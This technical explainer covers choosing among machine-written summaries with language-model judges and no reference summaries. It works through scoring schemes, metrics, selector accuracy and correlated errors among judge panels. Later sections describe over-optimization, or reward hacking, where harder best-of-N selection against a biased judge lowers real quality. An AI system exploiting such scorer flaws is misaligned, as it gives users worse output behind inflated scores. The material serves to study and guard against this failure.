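# Selecting machine-written summaries with language models as judges and no reference labels

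## How a summary is generated and selected without references

Automatic summarization means using a program to condense a document into a short text that keeps its main content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these summaries, and they seldom write the same one twice. Some summarization systems use that variation by collecting several summaries of one document (the candidates, which together form a pool) and keeping the one that looks best. The component that chooses, called the selector, can be a formula or a vote, but it is often a language model prompted to score or compare the candidates. This may be the same model that wrote them or a different one. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

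A reference-free selector chooses among candidate summaries using only the source document and the candidates themselves. Research on summarization has long relied on reference summaries, which are human-written texts treated as the correct answer for a document, so that a program can grade a new summary by how closely it resembles the reference. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no reference, because someone who already has a good human summary doesn't need a machine-written one. References are also expensive, prohibitively so in specialized fields, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-ReSum*.

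### From document to chosen summary

Take this invented news item as the document:

> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. The bridge will close on 3 March and reopen in September. In January engineers found rust in two of its main beams. The repairs will cost £1.8 million, and the county will pay half. Buses will run along Station Road during the closure.

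Three requests for a summary might bring back these candidates:

- A: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close from 3 March until September because engineers found rust in two main beams. The county will pay half of the £1.8 million repair bill.
- B: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for repairs in March.
- C: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close from 3 March until September because its beams have rusted. The county will pay the full £1.8 million repair bill. Buses will use Station Road.

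Candidate A leaves out the buses. Candidate B is true but thin. Candidate C includes the buses and gets the money wrong.

The system next has a judge rate each summary. Nguyen and colleagues prompt the judge with the document and one summary, and have it rate clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, with a sentence or two of explanation for each rating. Suppose a careful judge gives A 5, 5 and 4 on the first three qualities, B 5, 5 and 2, and C 5, 2 and 4. The totals are 14, 12 and 11, so the system keeps A. But if the judge overlooks the word "full", C's accuracy rating rises to 5 and C ties with A. A judge that gives any extra weight to the buses will then put C first, and the reader will get a summary that contains a false statement about public money, with no sign that a better one existed.

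### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. A program can use these probabilities to generate several texts. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at every step and ends with that many complete texts, though the user usually sees only the first. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so each run produces a different text. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) used two kinds of beam search and two kinds of sampling, taking 15 summaries from each to get 60 candidates per document. For a later system, *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) drew 20 samples per document from ChatGPT, using settings chosen to make the samples more diverse.

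Using different models can also produce varied candidates. In *Multi-LLM Text Summarization*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the same request for a summary of around 160 words. In another run, they gave each model a different prompt. Whatever the method, selection helps only if the candidates differ in quality. The most a selector can gain is the headroom, which is the difference in quality between a random pick and the best candidate in the pool.

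### Ways of choosing

Scoring each candidate separately, as in the example, takes one call to the judge per candidate. This was already cheap in 2023, when ratings for 1,600 summaries in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* cost about $3.20 per pass over the set, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 times as much for human raters. However, a five-point scale is coarse, so good candidates tie. The system also needs a rule for combining the ratings. Adding them lets good style make up for a false statement, whereas Nguyen and colleagues prefer the summary whose lowest rating is highest. With the careful judge's ratings above, that rule gives A a 4 and both rivals a 2. When several judges rate the same summary, Nguyen and colleagues' system can average the scores, take the most common one, or pass all the scores and explanations to another model for a final decision.

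A judge can instead compare candidates two at a time, and the candidate with the most wins is selected. A direct comparison makes the judge choose between candidates that might tie if rated separately. But it takes more computation, because a pool of *k* candidates contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 3 pairs for the bridge story and 190 for a pool of 20, and the number of comparisons doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The preferences may also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

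Putting all the candidates into one prompt and asking for the best avoids the arithmetic. Fang and colleagues do this in the centralized version of their system. One model reads all the candidates under neutral labels such as "agent_1", which hide which model wrote each one, and returns the label of the best one with a confidence from 0 to 10.

In the decentralized version, every model that wrote a summary also votes, and it may vote for its own. A summary needs more than half the votes to win. If none gets a majority in a single-round run, the system uses a designated model's summary. This matters most with two models, because any disagreement between them leaves no majority.

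A selector can also choose without a judge by consensus selection, which measures how closely each candidate resembles the others and keeps the most typical one. A simple measure of resemblance doubles the number of words that two texts share and divides by their combined length. Candidates A and C have 32 and 33 words and share 24, so they score 48/65, or 0.74. A and B score 0.45, and B and C score 0.40. A has the highest average score at 0.60, followed by C at 0.57 and B at 0.43. The method relies on a false detail appearing in only one candidate. Here it picks the right summary by a small margin, since the false detail reduces C's overlap by only a word or two. If two of the three candidates had contained the same mistake, it would have raised their scores.

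### Merging and revising are different operations

A selector returns one of the candidates unchanged, while some related systems write a new summary. SummaFusion, which Ravaut and colleagues describe among earlier work, writes one from all the candidates. Merging A and C this way could add the buses to A and produce a summary better than any candidate, but it could just as easily carry over the word "full".

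Revision starts from a single summary. In the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, a judge rates the first draft, the system turns every rating below a threshold into written feedback, and the model writes a new version. This repeats until all the ratings pass or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out, the system returns the version with the best ratings, so revision can end with selection among the drafts. The multi-round form of Fang and colleagues' system also combines revision and selection, because from the second round on each writer receives the previous round's summaries before it writes.

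### How researchers measure a summary

Researchers need a measure of quality that the selector did not use to check whether it chose well. The most common family of measures is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. Suppose an editor wrote this reference for the bridge story: "The Mill Street bridge will close for repairs until September." ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with it. The usual form of ROUGE-1 balances the share of the reference's words found in the summary against the share of the summary's words found in the reference, which is the same calculation as the word overlap above.

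| Candidate | Sentences without errors | Key facts included | ROUGE-1 against the reference | Average overlap with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Candidate B has by far the highest ROUGE score because the editor happened to write a short summary. A and C score almost the same, although A is accurate and C is not. A different editor's summary would have produced a different ranking.

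Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU for machine translation. It measures the share of the candidate's words and phrases (up to four words long) that occur in the reference, counting a repeated word or phrase only as many times as the reference contains it. A "translation" made of the word "the" seven times therefore scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", which contains only two. A separate penalty stops very short texts from scoring well. Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU has to match human judgment only on average over a whole test set and that scores for individual sentences will often stray from it, whereas a selector works on one document at a time.

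Neither count detects paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduces a metric of the same name that represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to correct this kind of error.

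Human readers can rate a summary without any reference. Four qualities come up most often:

- Coverage is the share of the source's main points that the summary includes. If the bridge story has five key facts (the closure, its dates, the rust, the cost and who pays it, the buses), A covers four.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which the summary keeps to what the source supports. C fails on the county's payment.
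- Coherence concerns how the sentences fit together. "It will reopen in September. The Mill Street bridge will close on 3 March" is accurate and incoherent.
- Conciseness is freedom from unimportant material. If A gained the sentence "The vote took place on Tuesday", one sentence in three would concern no key fact.

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts and paid crowd workers rated similar qualities from 1 to 5. Later projects counted sentences and facts instead. *UniSumEval* (2024) defines faithfulness as the percentage of sentences that are factually correct, coverage (which it calls completeness) as the percentage of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and conciseness as the percentage of sentences that match a key fact. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) used the same three percentages, and the human work for 420 summaries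 cost more than $750. A model can also do this kind of checking. In *FineSurE* (2024), a model is given a summary and a list of key facts and judges whether the summary supports each fact.

Human judgment is also unreliable. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) tried the four SummEval qualities, found agreement between annotators close to zero, and kept only coherence and consistency (its term for faithfulness). References are no more reliable. Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate some of the human-written references in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles. One reference, about a plane over the Baltic Sea, averaged 1.7 out of 5 for consistency from the experts and 3.4 from crowd workers.

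### Where human labels can still enter

"Without labels" means that the selector has no reference summary or human rating for the document when it chooses. Labels may still have shaped the system earlier. Developers train chat models on people's preferences between answers, so a prompted judge has already learned from a good deal of human supervision, even if none of it concerned the document being summarized. The judge's training data may also have included the test material. Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been trained on the datasets they used to test it.

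References can also influence a method less visibly, through its settings. SummScore, the selector in that same paper, adds up eight measurements of each candidate and trains no neural network, and the paper calls it purely unsupervised. Yet one of the eight rewards candidates close to the dataset's average summary length, which has to be obtained from existing summaries. The method sets its weights using a stand-in for the reference, such as the document's first three sentences. For a second set of experiments, the researchers used whichever stand-in had scored best against references on each dataset in the first set. This is a small amount of supervision, but a user with a new kind of document and no references could not repeat the steps exactly. The 160-word length requested in Fang and colleagues' prompt may also reflect the references, since the abstracts that served as references for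 their scientific papers average 164 words. Matching the reference length helps a ROUGE score, whatever the reason for the match.

Both papers score the results against references after selection, so the selection itself uses no references. This scoring becomes a problem when developers try many prompts or judges, keep the version with the highest ROUGE, and report that version's score on the same documents.

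### From trained rerankers to label-free selection

The earlier systems, known as rerankers, learned from references. In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) used the summarization model BART to write 16 candidates per article and trained a second model, RoBERTa, to rank them by ROUGE score. After training, RoBERTa needed only the source and the candidates, and its choices raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.39 to 46.67 on a scale of 100. SummaReranker, which was trained to predict which candidate would score highest on each of several measures, reached 47.16. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a single model both to write and to rank, and reached 47.78. They also showed that the probabilities an ordinary summarizer assigns to its candidates are a poor guide to their quality. BART gave its best candidate for an article a higher probability than its worst only 54.8% of the time,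 compared with 79.6% for their trained model. SummScore, released in December 2022, did not use references, and Ravaut and colleagues present it as the first system to rerank summaries without supervision. They mention a concurrent proposal by Suzgun and colleagues to choose by majority vote, with BERTScore as the measure of agreement. Prompted judges came into use for rating summaries in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Fang and colleagues had used them to select summaries.

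## What a selector's accuracy does to the quality of the chosen summary

The share of the headroom a system gains depends on how reliably its selector picks the better candidates. Simple arithmetic gives the gain for two candidates, but larger pools require assumptions about how the judge errs. Whether adding candidates keeps helping or eventually lowers the quality of the chosen summary depends on those assumptions.

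### Two candidates

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and that the better of two summaries is ahead by a gap *g*. It then lies *g*/2 above the average of the two, and the other lies *g*/2 below. A selector with accuracy *a* picks the better summary with probability *a* and the worse one with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected quality of its choice is

average + *a* × *g*/2 − (1 − *a*) × *g*/2 = average + (2*a* − 1) × *g*/2

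If two candidate summaries have an average quality of 0.60 and differ by 0.10, a selector with 70% accuracy gives an expected quality of 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. A coin toss would give 0.60, and an oracle that always picks the better summary would give 0.65. The selector therefore gains 0.02 over a coin toss, which is 40% of the 0.05 headroom. The gain is this small because a coin toss already picks the better summary half the time.

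This holds for any distribution of quality. Across many documents, the gain is half the average of (2*a* − 1) × *g*, so a mistake lowers the gain more where the gap is wide. Suppose half the documents have a gap of 0.02 and half a gap of 0.18, which still averages 0.10. A selector that is right on 55% of the close pairs and 85% of the wide ones has an average accuracy of 70% and gains 0.032. If the two accuracies are swapped, the gain drops to 0.008.

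Judges tend to err more often when two candidates are close in quality, where a wrong choice does less harm. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using stored quality labels as the truth. In direct comparisons, its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart.

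The same test shows how ties reduce a selector's accuracy. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. The selector has to choose at random between tied answers, so each tie counts as half a correct choice. On that count, accuracy was 60.5% with separate scores and 80.6% with direct comparisons. The selector captured 21.1% and 61.2% of the headroom, respectively, almost exactly 2*a* − 1 in both cases. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier. In stricter tests on pools of four that took account of the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring.

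### Larger pools

With more candidates, accuracy on pairs no longer settles the result, because it leaves open how the selector does at the top of the pool. The usual simplification is that quality and score both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each pool. Let σ be the spread of quality, meaning its standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same document. The derivation then takes three steps:

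1. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the pool's average.
2. The highest of *k* such scores is on average *m*(*k*), the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
3. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality ρσ above average.

The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

gain = ρ × σ × *m*(*k*)

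The oracle has ρ = 1, so the headroom is σ × *m*(*k*) and a selector captures the fraction ρ of it, whatever the size of the pool. For σ = 0.10 the results are:

| Candidates (*k*) | *m*(*k*) | Headroom | Gain at ρ = 0.4 | Gain at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.142 | 0.057 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.177 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

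A more accurate judge can improve the chosen summary as much as a much larger pool of candidates can. Choosing from four candidates at ρ = 0.7 improves quality slightly more than choosing from 16 at ρ = 0.4.

In this model, a selector with correlation ρ picks the better of two candidates with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63% accuracy on pairs, and 70% accuracy requires a correlation of 0.59. A selector with 70% accuracy captures 59% of the headroom here, instead of the 40% in the first example, because normally distributed errors mostly lead to wrong choices when the two candidates are close in quality.

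The headroom added by each extra candidate shrinks quickly. It averages about 0.23σ per candidate when going from two candidates to four, 0.10σ from four to eight, and 0.04σ from eight to 16. The *k*th candidate has only a 1 in *k* chance of scoring higher than all the earlier ones, and when it does, the margin is usually smaller than it was for earlier top scorers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no method can gain more than σ√(2*K*) if the quality of each possible response is treated as an independent normal draw. *K*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected outputs depart from what the writing model would produce on its own. For the best of *k* samples, *K* is ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*, so the limit is 0.62σ for two candidates and 1.92σ for 16, slightly above the oracle's 0.56σ and 1.77σ.

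Their second limit applies to judges trained on comparisons between responses. The gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra training data also has diminishing returns. They tested this on judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human raters, and the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A prompted judge has no comparable count of training comparisons, so only the first limit applies to it directly.

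The claim that a selector captures the fraction ρ of the headroom is easy to check. Landesberg had five judges score pools of four chatbot answers to each of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a pool | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
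| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns agree to within six percentage points for every judge, even though real scores are lumpy and far from normal. The first column, which developers usually report, is consistently too optimistic. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that scores all of those answers low will agree well with the labels overall. That agreement doesn't help the judge choose among the answers to one prompt. In Landesberg's main test of 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

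The problem may be worse when all the candidates come from one model and resemble one another. In a small pilot of this kind, with just 24 prompts, the selector captured only 2.2% of the headroom despite an overall correlation of 0.70.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether the captured share stays constant as the pool grows, using school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. A single answer was right 49.1% of the time, and the oracle reached 63.6% with two candidates and 75.0% with four. A judge that compared answers in pairs captured 76.7% of the headroom between a single answer and the oracle when there were two candidates, and 79.5% when there were four. The share captured by a judge that scored answers separately fell from about 54% to 47%, because with four candidates its top score was tied on 80.4% of the problems.

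Ties also limit the gain. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that when scores fall into a fixed number of levels, the success rate in large pools approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are right. The proof covers answers that are either right or wrong and assumes independent candidates, but the same reasoning applies to summaries rated from 1 to 5. Once nearly every pool contains a summary rated 5, the system picks at random among the 5s, and adding candidates can't raise the average quality of the chosen summary above the average quality of the 5s.

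### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the judge's score is the summary's true quality plus random noise independent of quality. The highest score in the pool then usually belongs to a fairly good summary whose score was also raised by noise. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Under the normal model, noise widens the spread of the scores from σ to σ/ρ. The winner's score is therefore on average σ*m*(*k*)/ρ above the pool's mean, but its quality is only ρσ*m*(*k*) above the mean. The fraction of the apparent gain that is real is ρ², or 16% at ρ = 0.4. At that accuracy, with eight candidates and σ = 0.10, the winning score would be 0.36 above average and the winning summary 0.057 better than average.

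Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same result in terms of variances. The expected quality of an output with a given score is the average quality plus (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). They assume that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, though the formula also holds approximately when the noise is very small.

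Despite the winner's curse, the candidate with the highest score is still the best guess, but its score tends to be too high. A developer who reports the average score of the winners will therefore overstate the system's quality, and more so with a larger pool. A rule that accepts any summary scoring above 4.5 will also let through more weak ones as the pool grows. Scoring the winner again with a second judge removes the exaggeration only if the second judge's errors are independent of the first's.

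### When one model usually writes the better summary

So far the comparison has been with a random pick. A user who knows that one model usually writes better summaries could instead use that model every time, which can be much harder for a selector to beat.

Suppose that model A's summary is better than model B's by 0.10 on 80% of documents and worse by 0.10 on the rest. Over 100 documents, a selector with 70% accuracy wrongly swaps A's summary for B's on 24 of the 80 where A is better, and correctly swaps it on 14 of the other 20. Those 10 extra bad swaps make the chosen summaries worse by 0.01 on average than always using A. At 80% accuracy, the 16 bad swaps and 16 good ones cancel out, so the selector helps only if it is right more than 80% of the time. An oracle that always picks the better summary would gain only 0.02 over always using A. The selector with 70% accuracy still beats a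 random pick by 0.02, so a developer who tests it only against random choice will believe that it works.

When the quality gap is the same size on every document, the break-even accuracy equals the share of documents on which the stronger model is better. Rare but large failures by the stronger model lower the break-even accuracy. If B were ahead by 0.30 on the 20% of documents where it is better, perhaps because A sometimes gets a central fact wrong, a selector would need only 57% accuracy to help.

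A system could also combine the judge's opinion with A's record. In the original example, when a judge with 70% accuracy prefers B, the probability that B is better is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 37%. It is therefore sensible to keep A's summary whichever one the judge prefers, which makes the judge redundant.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) reports a loss of this kind on questions with known answers. Its label-free selector compared two models' answers and kept the one with the higher average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the words were under the model that wrote them. Across 48 pairs of models, this rule scored 3.7 percentage points below always using the stronger model. It was significantly worse in 24 pairs and significantly better in none. A selector trained on questions with known answers scored 1.2 points above the stronger model.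 The log-probability rule is a weak judge, so its results are little evidence of how a strong prompted judge would perform.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* points out that finding out which model is stronger also takes labels. A user with no labels may have to guess, and in the example above a wrong guess lowers quality by 0.06 per document. For that user, a selector with 70% accuracy is a reasonable hedge. If even a small set of rated summaries is available, always using the stronger model is the baseline to beat.

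Adding a weaker model can increase the headroom. Iyengar works out that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, the second model must do better than the first on the tasks that the first keeps failing. Its average score matters much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates, so combining them offered less than their separate results might suggest.

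### Why quality can fall as the pool grows

Under the normal model, a poor judge misses most of the possible gain in quality, but each extra candidate still helps a little. Extra candidates may not help if the judge has a systematic error, such as a bias toward long summaries.

When length is unrelated to quality, a judge's bias toward longer summaries acts much like noise within a single pool and only lowers ρ. Averaging several ratings from the same judge would reduce real noise but not this bias. A bias is more serious when it favors a feature that indicates a bad summary.

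Imagine that one summary in 50 is padded with repetition and has a quality of 0.40, and that the judge always gives padded summaries the top score. The other summaries average 0.60 with σ = 0.10, and the judge ranks them with ρ = 0.4. As the pool grows, the judge picks better from the ordinary summaries, but it is also more likely to find a padded one:

| Candidates | Chance that the pool has a padded summary | Expected quality of the choice |
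|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.596 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.614 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.622 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.619 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.596 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.548 |

Quality peaks at around four candidates, is back at the level of a random pick by 16, and is well below it at 32. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking, where selecting harder for a score eventually lowers the quality the score was supposed to measure. The flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on random pairs only from 63% to about 61%, so a test on such pairs would barely detect it.

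In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models, which learn to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. They then sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest score, a method now known as best-of-N. They also tried selecting by ROUGE, a word-overlap score. As the number of samples grew, people's preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE did worse even though it requires the reference summary, which the reward models did not see when scoring.

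The same paper reports a larger decline, in which the reward model's scores became opposed to people's preferences. This happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the writing model to raise those scores, so it is weaker evidence about selection. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76.4% of the time.

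Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in more detail. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected the best of *n* responses to general instructions by the smaller model's score and checked the choice with the large one. True quality followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

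where *d* is the square root of the divergence ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and α and β are constants for each judge. The curve rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then declines. The researchers fitted it on pools of up to 1,000 and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Because *d* grows so slowly, that sixtyfold increase raised it only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had smaller values of β and so declined less.

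Independent normal noise cannot produce such a peak, because true quality would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, a judge may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and selection then picks answers so long that this is no longer true. But they used one model to imitate another, and human readers might disagree with a judge in different ways.

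### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

Since 2025, theorists have tried to establish when a decline must happen. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on how much worse the chosen output can be than what a strong comparison model would write. The limit has two parts, the first of which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows as ε√*N*, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on outputs drawn from the writing model.

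The √*N* arises because selecting from *N* samples can make a rare output up to *N* times as likely as in a single draw. If the judge errs mostly on rare outputs, the average squared error of the chosen output can be *N* times the usual one. Ignoring constant factors, a judge with a typical error of 0.05 could then lose 0.20 with 16 candidates and 0.40 with 64. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which losses grow at this rate. They assume independent samples and a bounded quality scale, but nothing about the judge except that its average error is small, so the result is a worst case. A judge whose errors are spread more evenly will do better.

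Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, replace the worst case with specific error distributions. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that the judge adds an error independent of quality. What matters then is how quickly large errors become rare:

- With normal errors, quality keeps rising toward the best possible.
- With errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, quality rises and then levels off.
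- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, quality eventually returns to the average of a random pick.

The summary chosen from a very large pool has an extreme score, and how well that score indicates quality depends on how the selector's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, one of 5 standard deviations is so much rarer than one of 4 that a very high score is good evidence of high quality as well as a large error. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

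Errors that vary more for bad outputs than for good ones can be worse than any of these. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can then make the chosen output worse, on average, than a random pick, because the highest scores go to the candidates with the most erratic ratings. In one simulation where quality fell, the judge still ranked outputs correctly 82.8% of the time.

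Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for answers that are either right or wrong. If right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have a wider spread, small pools favor the right answers and large pools the wrong ones. With normal scores, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at a pool size of roughly

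*n*\* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

If the averages are 1 apart, this happens at about seven candidates when the spreads differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A small change in how erratically a judge scores bad answers can determine whether over-optimization matters in practice. A judge that usually penalizes invented facts but sometimes gives full marks to fluent ones would fit this pattern.

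A judge that only accepts or rejects has a simpler limit. Suppose that 60% of candidates are faithful, and that the judge accepts 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the others. Then 54/(54 + 12), or 82%, of accepted candidates are faithful. In Iyengar's formula, a system that picks at random among accepted candidates approaches this figure as the number of candidates grows, but never exceeds it. With four candidates, it is within about one percentage point. The formula assumes that candidates for the same document are independent.

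Tests on real outputs suggest that an outright decline in quality is uncommon but can begin with few candidates. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general-knowledge questions, instruction following and programming), with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, all of them in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. One reward model did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others did worse than a random pick from two candidates onward and lost 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32. None of the tasks was summarization, where quality is a matter of degree and a single invented detail may be hard to see.

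Several of these papers propose remedies. Huang and colleagues choose at random among high-scoring outputs, giving more weight to higher scores, so a single wrongly scored output can't win every time. They prove this keeps the shortfall below a fixed limit however large the pool gets. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also treats uncertain scores pessimistically when selecting, without retraining the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes how strongly the system selects.

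A simpler precaution is to limit the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues choose the limit using a sample of outputs with known quality. This gained 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points on average over all 65. Yano and colleagues' version needs no labels. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the judge's scores, assumes that the one with the higher average contains the right answers, and stops sampling just before the other curve, because of its wider spread, becomes more likely to produce the highest score. That assumption fails if the judge prefers a whole class of bad summaries, and the rule will then treat them as the good ones.

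## How errors build up over votes, document chunks and rounds

The calculations so far cover one choice by one selector. Many systems combine several choices by collecting votes from several judges, choosing a summary for each part of a long document before merging them, or repeating the whole process with earlier summaries as extra input. Extra votes can correct a mistake, but later steps can also make it permanent or copy it.

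### Several judges

When a system averages the scores of several judges, each judge's error has two parts. One is shared by all of them, such as a bias toward long summaries, and the other is the judge's own. Averaging cancels out much of the second part and none of the first. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *c*, the average of *m* judges has an error variance of

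*s*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) / *m*

With independent errors it would be *s*²/*m*. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*)

Five judges with *c* = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is about 1.7 here. Suppose each judge alone captures 40% of the headroom under the normal model of the previous section. Five judges with independent errors would capture 70%. With *c* = 0.6, five judges would capture 47%, and an unlimited number would capture 49%.

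A majority vote improves accuracy less when judges make the same errors. If five judges each pick the better of two summaries 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all err on the same documents, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors can change the result of a vote among several summaries. If two of five voters pick the best summary, it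 wins when the other three all pick different summaries, but loses when those three pick the same poor one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Checking a summary against its source is a similar task. The study treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best.

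Using different developers' models did little to make the errors independent. The highest error correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Some shared errors may reflect questions on which people also disagree, since Kohli deliberately included many of those. But even on the easiest items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

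Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of chatbot answers. These are their results on 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
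| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures how little the judges repeat one another, not how accurate they are. The small models have nearly the highest effective number, but their majority vote is by far the least accurate, partly because ties count as errors and 13% of their votes were tied. The three strongest models have the lowest effective number and the most accurate majority vote, though voting adds little to the accuracy of one of them alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the majority vote of these three was right 68% of the time, slightly below the 71% average for a single judge. The mixed panel of 11 did best on that dataset, at 71.3%.

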